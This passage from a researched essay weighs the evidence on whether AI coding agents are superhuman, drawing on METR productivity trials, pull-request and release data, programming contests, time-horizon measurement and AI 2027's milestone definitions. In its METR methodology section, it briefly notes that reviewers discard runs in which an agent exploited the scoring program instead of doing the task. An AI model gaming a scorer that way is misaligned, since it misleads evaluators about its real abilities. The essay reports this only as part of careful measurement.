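This result is no reason to think that agents slow experts down today. Becker and colleagues expected that AI might bring substantial gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and earlier laboratory experiments had found that it cut the time for more artificial tasks by 21% to 56%. One participant wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that he held back some tasks that felt important or daunting because he didn't want to risk being randomly assigned to do them without AI. Big open-ended jobs, where AI might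 have helped most, were also hard to fit into the study.

That problem also made the results of the follow-up experiment unreliable. METR (2026) began the experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and collected more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. These reductions are equivalent to speedups of about 1.2x (1 ÷ 0.82) and 1.04x (1 ÷ 0.96).

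METR considers the result unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

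*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing people and tasks with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. If that is roughly the upper limit for late 2025, many engineers were still overestimating their gains. But statistical correction can reveal little about developers who never signed up, and they may be the expert delegators the argument from speed is about.

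### Time saved and work done

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense because people tend to do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a long time and that the project hardly needs.

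Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public output from two of the seven and is confident that both overstated their gain. The sample was also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied.

An engineer may be right that an agent did a task in a fifth of the time but wrong about how much this sped up the work as a whole. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example in which AI cuts the time for some tasks by 80%, but output rises by only about 17% because those tasks have a weight of 11% in the total. If the engineer would never have done the task by hand, the estimate also overstates the time saved. For that reason, the research group Epoch AI treats estimates of this kind as an upper bound. So does METR's *Exploratory transcript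 analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff on the tasks they gave Claude Code. Kwa (2026) similarly points out that although Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024, this doesn't mean they do eight times as much research.

Researchers have not agreed on what to measure, and it would help if they did. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using five. They conclude that AI can support productivity but that the evidence does not yet allow a simple answer that holds in every setting.

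### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most useful recent evidence on whether experts get code sooner by delegating comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, so this was close to a best case.

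The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 30 ÷ 22, or 1.36.

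On this basis, developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the gain grew with use to about 1.5x. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected all developers at the same time. It may be due to AI (such as better models or automatic reviewers) or to something else, so He and colleagues put AI's total effect between 1.5x and 2.09x.

They are fairly sure of the effect's direction but less sure of its size. The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and productive people may use it more. Two stricter estimation methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, down from 42%. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, although these methods probably understate a gain that builds up over time.

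Engineers told to produce twice as many pull requests don't seem to have cut the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine upkeep did. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain.

The results also help explain METR's first trial. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. Developers in METR's trial worked on projects that were ten years old on average. The argument from speed might therefore hold for an engineer's work on a new service but not for the same engineer's work on a legacy system.

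### Whether the code is worse

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. If agents had been adding many obvious faults to the product, developers would have had to revert many more changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature.

But people were looking at less of the code. The number of pull requests tripled as the company grew, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% before the change to 68% at the end, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took on more of the work, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end.

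Laxer review should let more faults through, and faults in a running product tend to show up whether or not anyone read the code, so the lack of a rise in reverts is real evidence that the agents' code was not much worse. But reverts don't capture faults that no one has noticed, or clumsy structure that makes later changes harder. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they cannot rule out harm that builds up more slowly. Other studies they review have mixed results. Some found that AI-written code brought lasting complexity, while in one controlled experiment later developers had no more trouble extending code that people had written with AI than code written without it.

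Using agents may also leave engineers with a poorer understanding of their code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which people built websites, either mostly by hand or by having an agent write the code. They then answered questions about their code and had to extend it. The agents raised productivity but harmed understanding. In the delegation example, an engineer who had never really read the code would need more than 30 minutes to repair each later defect.

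Understanding the code less well is a reason for an engineer not to delegate. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the agent's skill as a coder, since a person who takes over a colleague's program also understands it less well than the colleague did. The argument from speed conflates these two issues because it depends on using the engineer's interest in delegating as evidence of the agent's skill.

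### From commits to releases

"Production-ready" is the most ambiguous term in the argument. It can mean that nothing would break if the code went live, which may be true of a pull request that passes its tests. But the reader presumably meant code that people can use, and the gains are smaller by that measure.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because a developer who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to adopters of two tools unrelated to AI and found very small effects.

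Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, by about 40%. With agents that work alongside the developer the increase was 140%, and with agents that also work unattended it was 180%. The increase was far from even along the path from a line of code to a finished product:

| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
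| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions of the software) | 1.3x |

Someone who judged agents by lines of code would think them seventeen times as productive as people, and someone who judged them by releases would see an improvement of 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with further effort, such as reviewing the code or deciding what belongs in the next version. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

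[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage, and *σ* measures how easily more code can replace human effort, with a value near zero meaning that it hardly can. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is one half, 2.8 times as much code produces only 1.24 times as much at the next stage, and an unlimited supply of code would produce 1.26 times as much, so a faster agent would add almost nothing. If *σ* were one half instead, the upper limit would be 1/(1 − *θ*), which has the same form as Brooks's limit on the gain from a tool that removes only the accidental difficulty.

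If this explanation is right, writing code was not the main limit on releases, so the small rise in releases isn't evidence against the agents' ability to write code. Agents could be superb coders in the narrow sense, and the number of releases would still barely rise until people reviewed code faster or trusted agents to review it.

The other possibility is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. The researchers looked for signs of this in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps also failed to find even a modest audience. It isn't clear from the data whether many of the additional apps are poor or users are slow to discover good ones.

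Counting releases also misses some work. A hotel site, for example, can put changes live every day without ever publishing a release. The figures come only from public projects, and only from the minority of developers who had published releases before they adopted AI. The study covers agents that developers adopted in 2025, and even He and colleagues' records end in April 2026, two months before Claude Fable 5. Today's agents need less correction, so both studies probably understate how much time an expert saves by delegating now. Whether they also understate the rise in finished software depends on how much of the reviewing and deciding people have since handed over to agents.

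## What "superhuman" requires: better than whom, at which tasks, how reliably

Calling a coding agent superhuman doesn't specify which people it is better than, or in what way. The people could be typical professionals, the best engineers at one company or the best in the world. The agent could beat them on speed, quality, cost or the range of work it can handle. The comparison also depends on whether both sides get the same time or the same money, and whether it uses the usual result or the worst one.

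Suppose the company behind the hotel-booking site asks an agent, a typical professional and its own best engineer to make the same 100 changes. A reviewer judges the results without knowing who wrote each one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Agent | Typical professional | Company's best engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable changes to search and page layout (of 60) | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Acceptable changes to payments (of 40) | 28 | 30 | 38 |
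| Acceptable changes in total (of 100) | 88 | 80 | 95 |
| Time per change | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Cost per change | $5 | $240 | $250 |
| Changes that would charge guests wrongly | 3 | 1 | 0 |

By the total, the agent is better than the typical professional and worse than the best engineer. It is twelve times as fast as the best engineer and costs a fiftieth as much. It outperforms both people on search and layout but does worse than both on payments. A cautious owner who looks only at the last row would not let it work on the payment code.

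The total also depends on how long the agent can work. In the two hours that the best engineer takes, it could make eleven more attempts at each of the 12 payment changes it got wrong. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-four chance of success on nine of them, and no chance on the other three because the agent misunderstands what the owner wants. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the eleven succeeds on any of those nine changes is 1 − 0.75^11, or about 96%. On average, the agent would then have nearly 97 acceptable changes, more than the best engineer. But this works only if a test can identify the successful attempt. If the engineer has to read twelve versions of every change, writing it by hand may be quicker.

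### Chess, Go and beating everybody

It is easier to judge whether a program is superhuman at chess than at coding. Both players start from the same position with the same time on the clock, the rules determine who has won, and there is a world champion to play against. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ a year later. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in 2016. By convention, the two sides need equal time but not equal resources. Deep Blue's win counted even though it examined some 200 million positions a second on special hardware.

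Ratings extend the comparison to players who never meet. In the Elo system that chess uses, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Codeforces, the largest site for competitive programming, rates programmers in a similar way, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) explains. But nothing stops its users from running an AI tool during a contest, so a rating there may no longer measure what a person can do alone.

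Even when there is a clear winner, people can set the bar for "superhuman" in different places. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale on which a system is "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms everyone. The paper rated Deep Blue and AlphaGo as virtuosos, although both had beaten top players, and rated later programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero as superhuman. An agent that outperformed 999 out of 1,000 engineers would not be a superhuman coder on this scale, though many people would call it one. The scale also covers programs that do only one thing, so an agent could be rated superhuman at implementing settled specifications but only competent at design.

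A program can also beat everybody in ordinary play and still have a terrible worst case. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while making moves elsewhere on the board, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Another program had found the weakness by playing KataGo over and over. Similarly, a coding agent's rare mistakes may not matter much in the layout of a web page, where nobody is looking for them, but an attacker who finds one in payment code can exploit it repeatedly.

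### Programming contests

Programming contests are the closest thing coders have to a chess match. According to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, faced six problems over two days. Each problem was worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for programs that handled only some of the cases. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students shared one computer and had five hours for 12 problems. A team got credit for a problem only if its program passed every hidden test. Both finals are supervised and forbid AI, so the results show how well people perform without it.

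OpenAI reported that its o3 model reached gold-medal level on the IOI 2024 problems. In September 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google attempted the ICPC World Finals problems under the same five-hour limit as the teams. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, Google's solved 10, and the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. The contest is open only to students, so it does not include all of the world's best programmers.

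The AtCoder World Tour Finals invite the world's top-ranked contestants. In July 2025, twelve of them met in Tokyo for the heuristic division, in which everyone spends ten hours on a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer. OpenAI's entry came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked there. Within two months, OpenAI's systems lost to this one professional and beat every student team at the ICPC. The type of problem may explain part of the difference. An ICPC program is either right or wrong, but in Tokyo a contestant could keep improving the score for ten hours, which rewards someone who knows which ideas are worth trying. Dębiak's victory doesn't show how the agents of December 2026 would perform, because they are many generations newer.

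By March 2026, a model that anyone could download had reached gold-medal level in programming contests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) presents an NVIDIA model that solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC finals, enough for fourth place. But the researchers generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, and two of the solved problems took more than 100 submissions. The ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's time for each wrong submission to a problem it later solves, so 100 wrong submissions would add more than 33 hours. On the IOI 2025 problems, the model scored 439 points when limited to 2,000 answers and 508 when limited to 5,000.

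Whether it is fair to allow so many attempts depends on what the contest is meant to compare. Chess fans accept that an engine examines millions of bad moves to find a good one, and 1,000 attempts by a small model may cost less than three people's labour. But a person who wants a working program usually has no hidden tests for checking 1,000 versions of it.

An overall score can also hide large differences between problems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared a system much weaker than the record holders with past IOI contestants. On a problem called Prisoner Challenge, the system scored 29 points above the average contestant and about 10 below the average gold medallist. On another problem, it scored less than half as much as the gold medallists. The average contestant's score barely changed from one problem to the next. People and machines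 find different things difficult, so the choice of problems partly determines which of them scores higher.

Programming contests leave out most of what programmers do for a living. The organisers supply a complete specification, the contestant writes a short program from scratch, and nobody has to maintain it. Contest results are therefore strong evidence about coders in the narrow sense, but only for an unusual kind of coding. The hard part of an ICPC problem is inventing an algorithm, which Brooks would have counted as essential difficulty. Most coding jobs involve careful work on existing code and little invention, so a system could win every contest and still introduce bugs when it changes an existing program.

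### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs people to have done the same tasks, but not to compete against the agent. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the examples of training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists attempts to fool it, which takes about four hours.

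About four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours and a fourth gives up. The human time for this task is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, which is 3 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used a value from an expert instead.

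Next, the agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success *p* to the human time *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by *β* each time the task length doubles. The number *α* reflects how capable the agent is. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). For the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, which gives 2^((*α* − ln 4)/*β*).

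*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of 5.5 implies a *β* of about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, so it should succeed at 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

A model with a 50% success rate can still be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can tell in advance which tasks the model will reliably complete can delegate much more safely than the 50% rate suggests.

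Although a time horizon is given in hours, it also does not measure how long the agent takes or how much it costs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent that took a month over a task that takes a person two hours would get the same credit as a faster one.

### How far the horizons reach

The horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. The table combines the January 2026 estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* with later ones reported by The Decoder and in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

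| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR's original estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. The estimate rose by 55% after METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised some of the existing ones, although the model had not changed. The same revision cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Differences of this size between two models may therefore reflect the choice of tasks more than the models' abilities.

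The intervals are so wide because there are few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest. People in the original study had to stop after eight hours, according to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

If Mythos Preview's curve falls as steeply as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 3 hours (16 hours divided by 5.5). Even 80% is too low for much of what programmers do. One of the main researchers behind METR's method notes that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Extending the same curve to 98% gives a horizon of about 8 minutes. This figure is only illustrative, because METR fits the whole curve with two numbers and the fit is least reliable at the ends. To measure a 99% horizon properly,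 METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, and almost all of them would have to be free of mistakes.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem in METR's data from 26 AI models. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, which better predicted success on tasks they had left out when fitting it. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

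*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results on the extended set of tasks. As relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress on judgement is harder to express in hours. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated the evaluations Claude Opus 5.5 designed "borderline above the bar", while the models' attempts a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

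Results from real workplaces are much weaker. For September 2026, Naam compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with about 12 minutes on real tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A success rate on real work is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would succeed. Employees sometimes hand an agent a task that nobody could complete as described, perhaps because the idea behind it doesn't work. If one short task in five were impossible, no coder could have an 80% horizon of any length. Naam discusses this objection to his argument. Impossible tasks could account for part of the gap, but they don't explain why none of Hong's six models met a standard that employees do meet.

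### Changing the human baseline

The people who set METR's task lengths average about five years of relevant experience. They come to each task without prior context, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in a familiar job. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster. If they needed half the time for every task, Mythos Preview's horizon measured against them would be 8 hours instead of 16, with no change in the agent's performance.

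*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. People vary so much that replacing typical participants with consistently faster or slower ones moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Mythos Preview, the range would be 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours shows that the task can take more than six. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of whether they have surpassed human coders.

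An agent's time horizon doesn't show whether it has overtaken anyone, because people fail at long tasks too. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would be poor if people succeeded at 90% of 16-hour tasks and impressive if they succeeded at 20%. To compare agents with people, one can fit the same kind of curve to people's results and find where the curves cross. In this invented example, the agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and GPT-5's *β*.

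| | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 91% | 64% | 36% |
| Professionals new to the task | 67% | 41% | 26% |
| Well-paid experts who know the code | 89% | 74% | 59% |

The agent's curve starts higher than either human curve but also falls faster. With *t* in hours and subscripts for the agent (A) and the humans (H), the curves cross at

*t* = 2^((*α*_A − *α*_H) / (*β*_A − *β*_H))

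Here *α* is 2.26 for the agent, 0.70 for the newcomers and 2.10 for the experts, and *β* is 0.565 for the agent and 0.35 for both groups of people. The agent outperforms the newcomers on tasks of up to about 150 hours, but the experts only on tasks shorter than 1 hour 40 minutes. Someone who tested the agent only against newcomers, on tasks within that 150-hour range, could honestly report that it was superhuman at every length they tried.

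The right comparison group depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to hire a contractor or run an agent should compare the agent with contractors. A claim that agents are better coders than people requires a comparison with experts, who should have the same incentives and AI-free tools that they normally have at work. This comparison is expensive because dozens of experts would have to spend days or weeks on tasks that somebody has already done.

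A benchmark that gives an agent a large, unfamiliar program tests design as well as coding. Before the agent can add Japanese names to the hotel search, it has to discover that every hotel name has a display form and a search form, and work out which of them the change affects. An employee who had worked on the site for five years would already know this. If the agent puts the new code in the wrong place, someone who uses "coder" in the narrow sense can object that it never received a settled specification.

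I don't think that excuses every failure in unfamiliar code, since even a narrow coder has to read code that other people wrote.

One way to separate the two abilities is to give the agent the same change twice, with and without a maintainer's note explaining where the change belongs. If the agent succeeds only with the note, it didn't understand the design. METR mostly avoids the problem by using self-contained tasks. Such tasks make its time horizons better evidence about the narrow sense of "coder", but they also remove the advantage that experienced employees have over newcomers.

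### Very large tasks that are easy to check

Agents do best when they can check their own work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the extreme case in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering): tasks that a program can check easily and that need few new ideas. As of March 1, 2026, he tentatively put the 50% time horizon of public models on such tasks somewhere between a month and several years, assuming the agent may spend about as much on computing and experiments as a person would cost.

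One of his examples is a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He also gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and tools, and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities or told them to keep going. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One project matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but lacked features and had bugs. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low in both.

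The agents did less well on an AI research task that required them to improve something experts had already optimised. They made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write a large set of tests and then keep changing its program until more of them pass. A bad decision usually shows up as a failed test, so it delays the project but doesn't ruin it. Easy checking also helps when companies train the models, because training works best on tasks that a program can score. The method works less well for software that is hard to build in small steps, such as systems in which many computers have to work at the same time.

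He had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's. By March he thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. He also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were between a third and a half as long as METR's, a far smaller gap than Naam found in November. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Naam looked at 80% success and used an extrapolation of METR's trend.

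A time horizon of several years is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than it sounds. Cotra points out that few projects are a single year-long task in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour task. Most consist of many shorter pieces that a team would divide up. An agent that can reliably do two weeks of work and keep good notes might therefore finish a two-year project using only the abilities it needs for two-week tasks. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by how long a large team would take, which would make many of them look much shorter.

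Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would reach years or even decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. If the 50% horizon were two working years (about 4,000 hours) and the 90% horizon were one eight-hour day, the first would be 500 times as long as the second. On GPT-5's curve, it is only about 15 times as long. A ratio of 500 would mean that success hardly depends on task length. The agent would fail mainly on particular kinds of task, however long they took a person, which is how Greenblatt interprets the success rate. A company's agent could then complete a project that would take a person two years but fail at a different one that would take a day.

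## Two forecasting definitions: the superhuman coder and the automated coder

Forecasting when coding will be automated requires a milestone that a company has either reached or not, even if its agents are better at some tasks than others. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, uses the "superhuman coder", or SC. The same group now uses the "automated coder", or AC, instead. The forecasters want to know when AI will speed up AI research, so both milestones concern coding inside an AI company, and an agent that could only build hotel-booking sites would not meet either, even if it built them perfectly.

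### The superhuman coder, clause by clause

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) summarises the superhuman coder (SC) as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, a company has an SC if 5% of its computing budget is enough to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and if those agents on average finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The agents must be able to do these tasks in any of the researchers' areas of expertise.

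The 5% is roughly the share of compute that Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI companies to be using for automated research by then. An agent with all the abilities of an SC would not qualify if it needed half the company's chips.

Speed here means how quickly the agent finishes a task, not how quickly it types or "thinks". But an agent could be 30 times as fast "on average" without finishing a whole project 30 times as fast. An agent that is 59 times as fast as the best engineer at half of the tasks and no faster at the other half has an average speed of 30 times the engineer's, yet a project made up equally of both kinds would still take just over half as long as before. The forecasters surely meant that the total time should shrink by a factor of 30, and for that, agents can't leave even a thirtieth of the work at human speed.

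The tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to have at least the research taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue) of a median researcher at a leading company, but their definition doesn't require this.

A company with 200 research engineers would have to be able to run 6,000 agents. Multiplying by the agents' 30-fold speed gives the equivalent of 180,000 engineers, but this figure can be too high or too low. It is too low when each step of a task depends on the one before, because speed then helps more than headcount. An agent that is 30 times as fast finishes a 160-hour task of this kind in 5 hours and 20 minutes, which no number of ordinary engineers could do. In a later correction to the forecast, Lifland counted a 30-fold increase in speed as equivalent to 30², or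 900, times as many people. By that conversion, the 6,000 agents are equivalent to 5.4 million engineers.

No company has useful work for so many agents. If each task would take the best engineer a month, the agents would finish 9,000 of them in an eight-hour day, and each of the 200 engineers would have to think of 45 worthwhile month-long tasks a day. Many tasks would also have to wait for experiments, which wouldn't run any faster. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore expected far less from the SC than one might from the number of agents. Their median estimates were that it would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast (Lifland) or 5.5 times as fast (Jurkovic). They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress would initially be 4.75 or 3.25 times as fast.

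### The gaps between a benchmark and the milestone

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models to forecast when the SC would arrive. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons. The other, to which Lifland gave more weight, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a small program run faster on an AI chip. Each task has a scoring program that agents can consult while they work. The median score for people who spent eight hours on a task was 0.66. The forecasters considered the benchmark "saturated" at 1.5, about what they thought the best human would achieve, and expected agents to reach that score in 2026.

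An agent at that level can match top engineers on jobs that change about 250 lines of code. The forecasters then listed what it would still lack and guessed how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, made its own estimates. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those above it.

| Gap | What the agent must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
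|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Finish month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, changing up to 10,000 lines | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Change over 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Interacting projects | Work across several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
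| Specialisation | Do the projects that AI companies really pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | Meet the full SC definition | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are not forecasts of the waiting time. The estimates are skewed towards long delays, which makes the median total delay longer than the sum of the medians, but the forecasters also expected AI to speed up progress, which would shorten the wait.

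The row on missing feedback matters most to the dispute over what a coder is. An SC has to deliver a project from a vague description, so it must choose the architecture and settle questions like those the hotel site's owner left open when asking for online cancellations. It therefore does much more than a narrow coder, although people may still tell it which experiments to run. In December 2025, one commenter called Claude superhuman at "pure coding tasks", which is a much lower standard.

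Lifland's six-month estimate for this gap is largely a guess. He estimated how much agents benefit from making many scored attempts and keeping the best one, then adjusted the result by intuition. He also admitted that progress on automatically scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected. Redwood Research has since found the same pattern in its results on easy-to-verify tasks.

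### FutureSearch's case for a later date

FutureSearch's median date for the SC was 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. Dan Schwarz, who took part in the forecast, explains the difference in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. His biggest disagreement was over feedback. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers may need about as long to produce training examples for it or to check an agent's results, so they could hardly develop an agent for such tasks in much less time. The forecast also cites a finding from RE-Bench that agents consulted the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times.

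Schwarz also thought the other forecasters underrated coordination and prioritisation. The SC definition leaves the choice of research direction to people, but other decisions about priorities remain. Even if the company only asks for one program to run faster, someone has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part, and how to put the parts together. FutureSearch added that agents would have to understand what dozens of colleagues want, much of which nobody writes down and all of which can change. It allowed 14.7 months for overlooked difficulties and considered agent communication the most likely of these.

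The SC definition supports this objection because it requires 6,000 agents to be productive at once, whereas a company could avoid some of the coordination by running a few very fast agents. Greenblatt's agents also had trouble choosing which ideas to pursue in early 2026, though agents may have improved since.

In a follow-up six months after the original forecast, the critics at FutureSearch (2025) cited Karpathy's October interview with Patel in support of their slower timeline. But within weeks, new models came out and Karpathy changed his mind about whether agents worked. This doesn't show that an SC is near, because agents can become very useful long before they close the last of the gaps.

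### The automated coder as a forced choice

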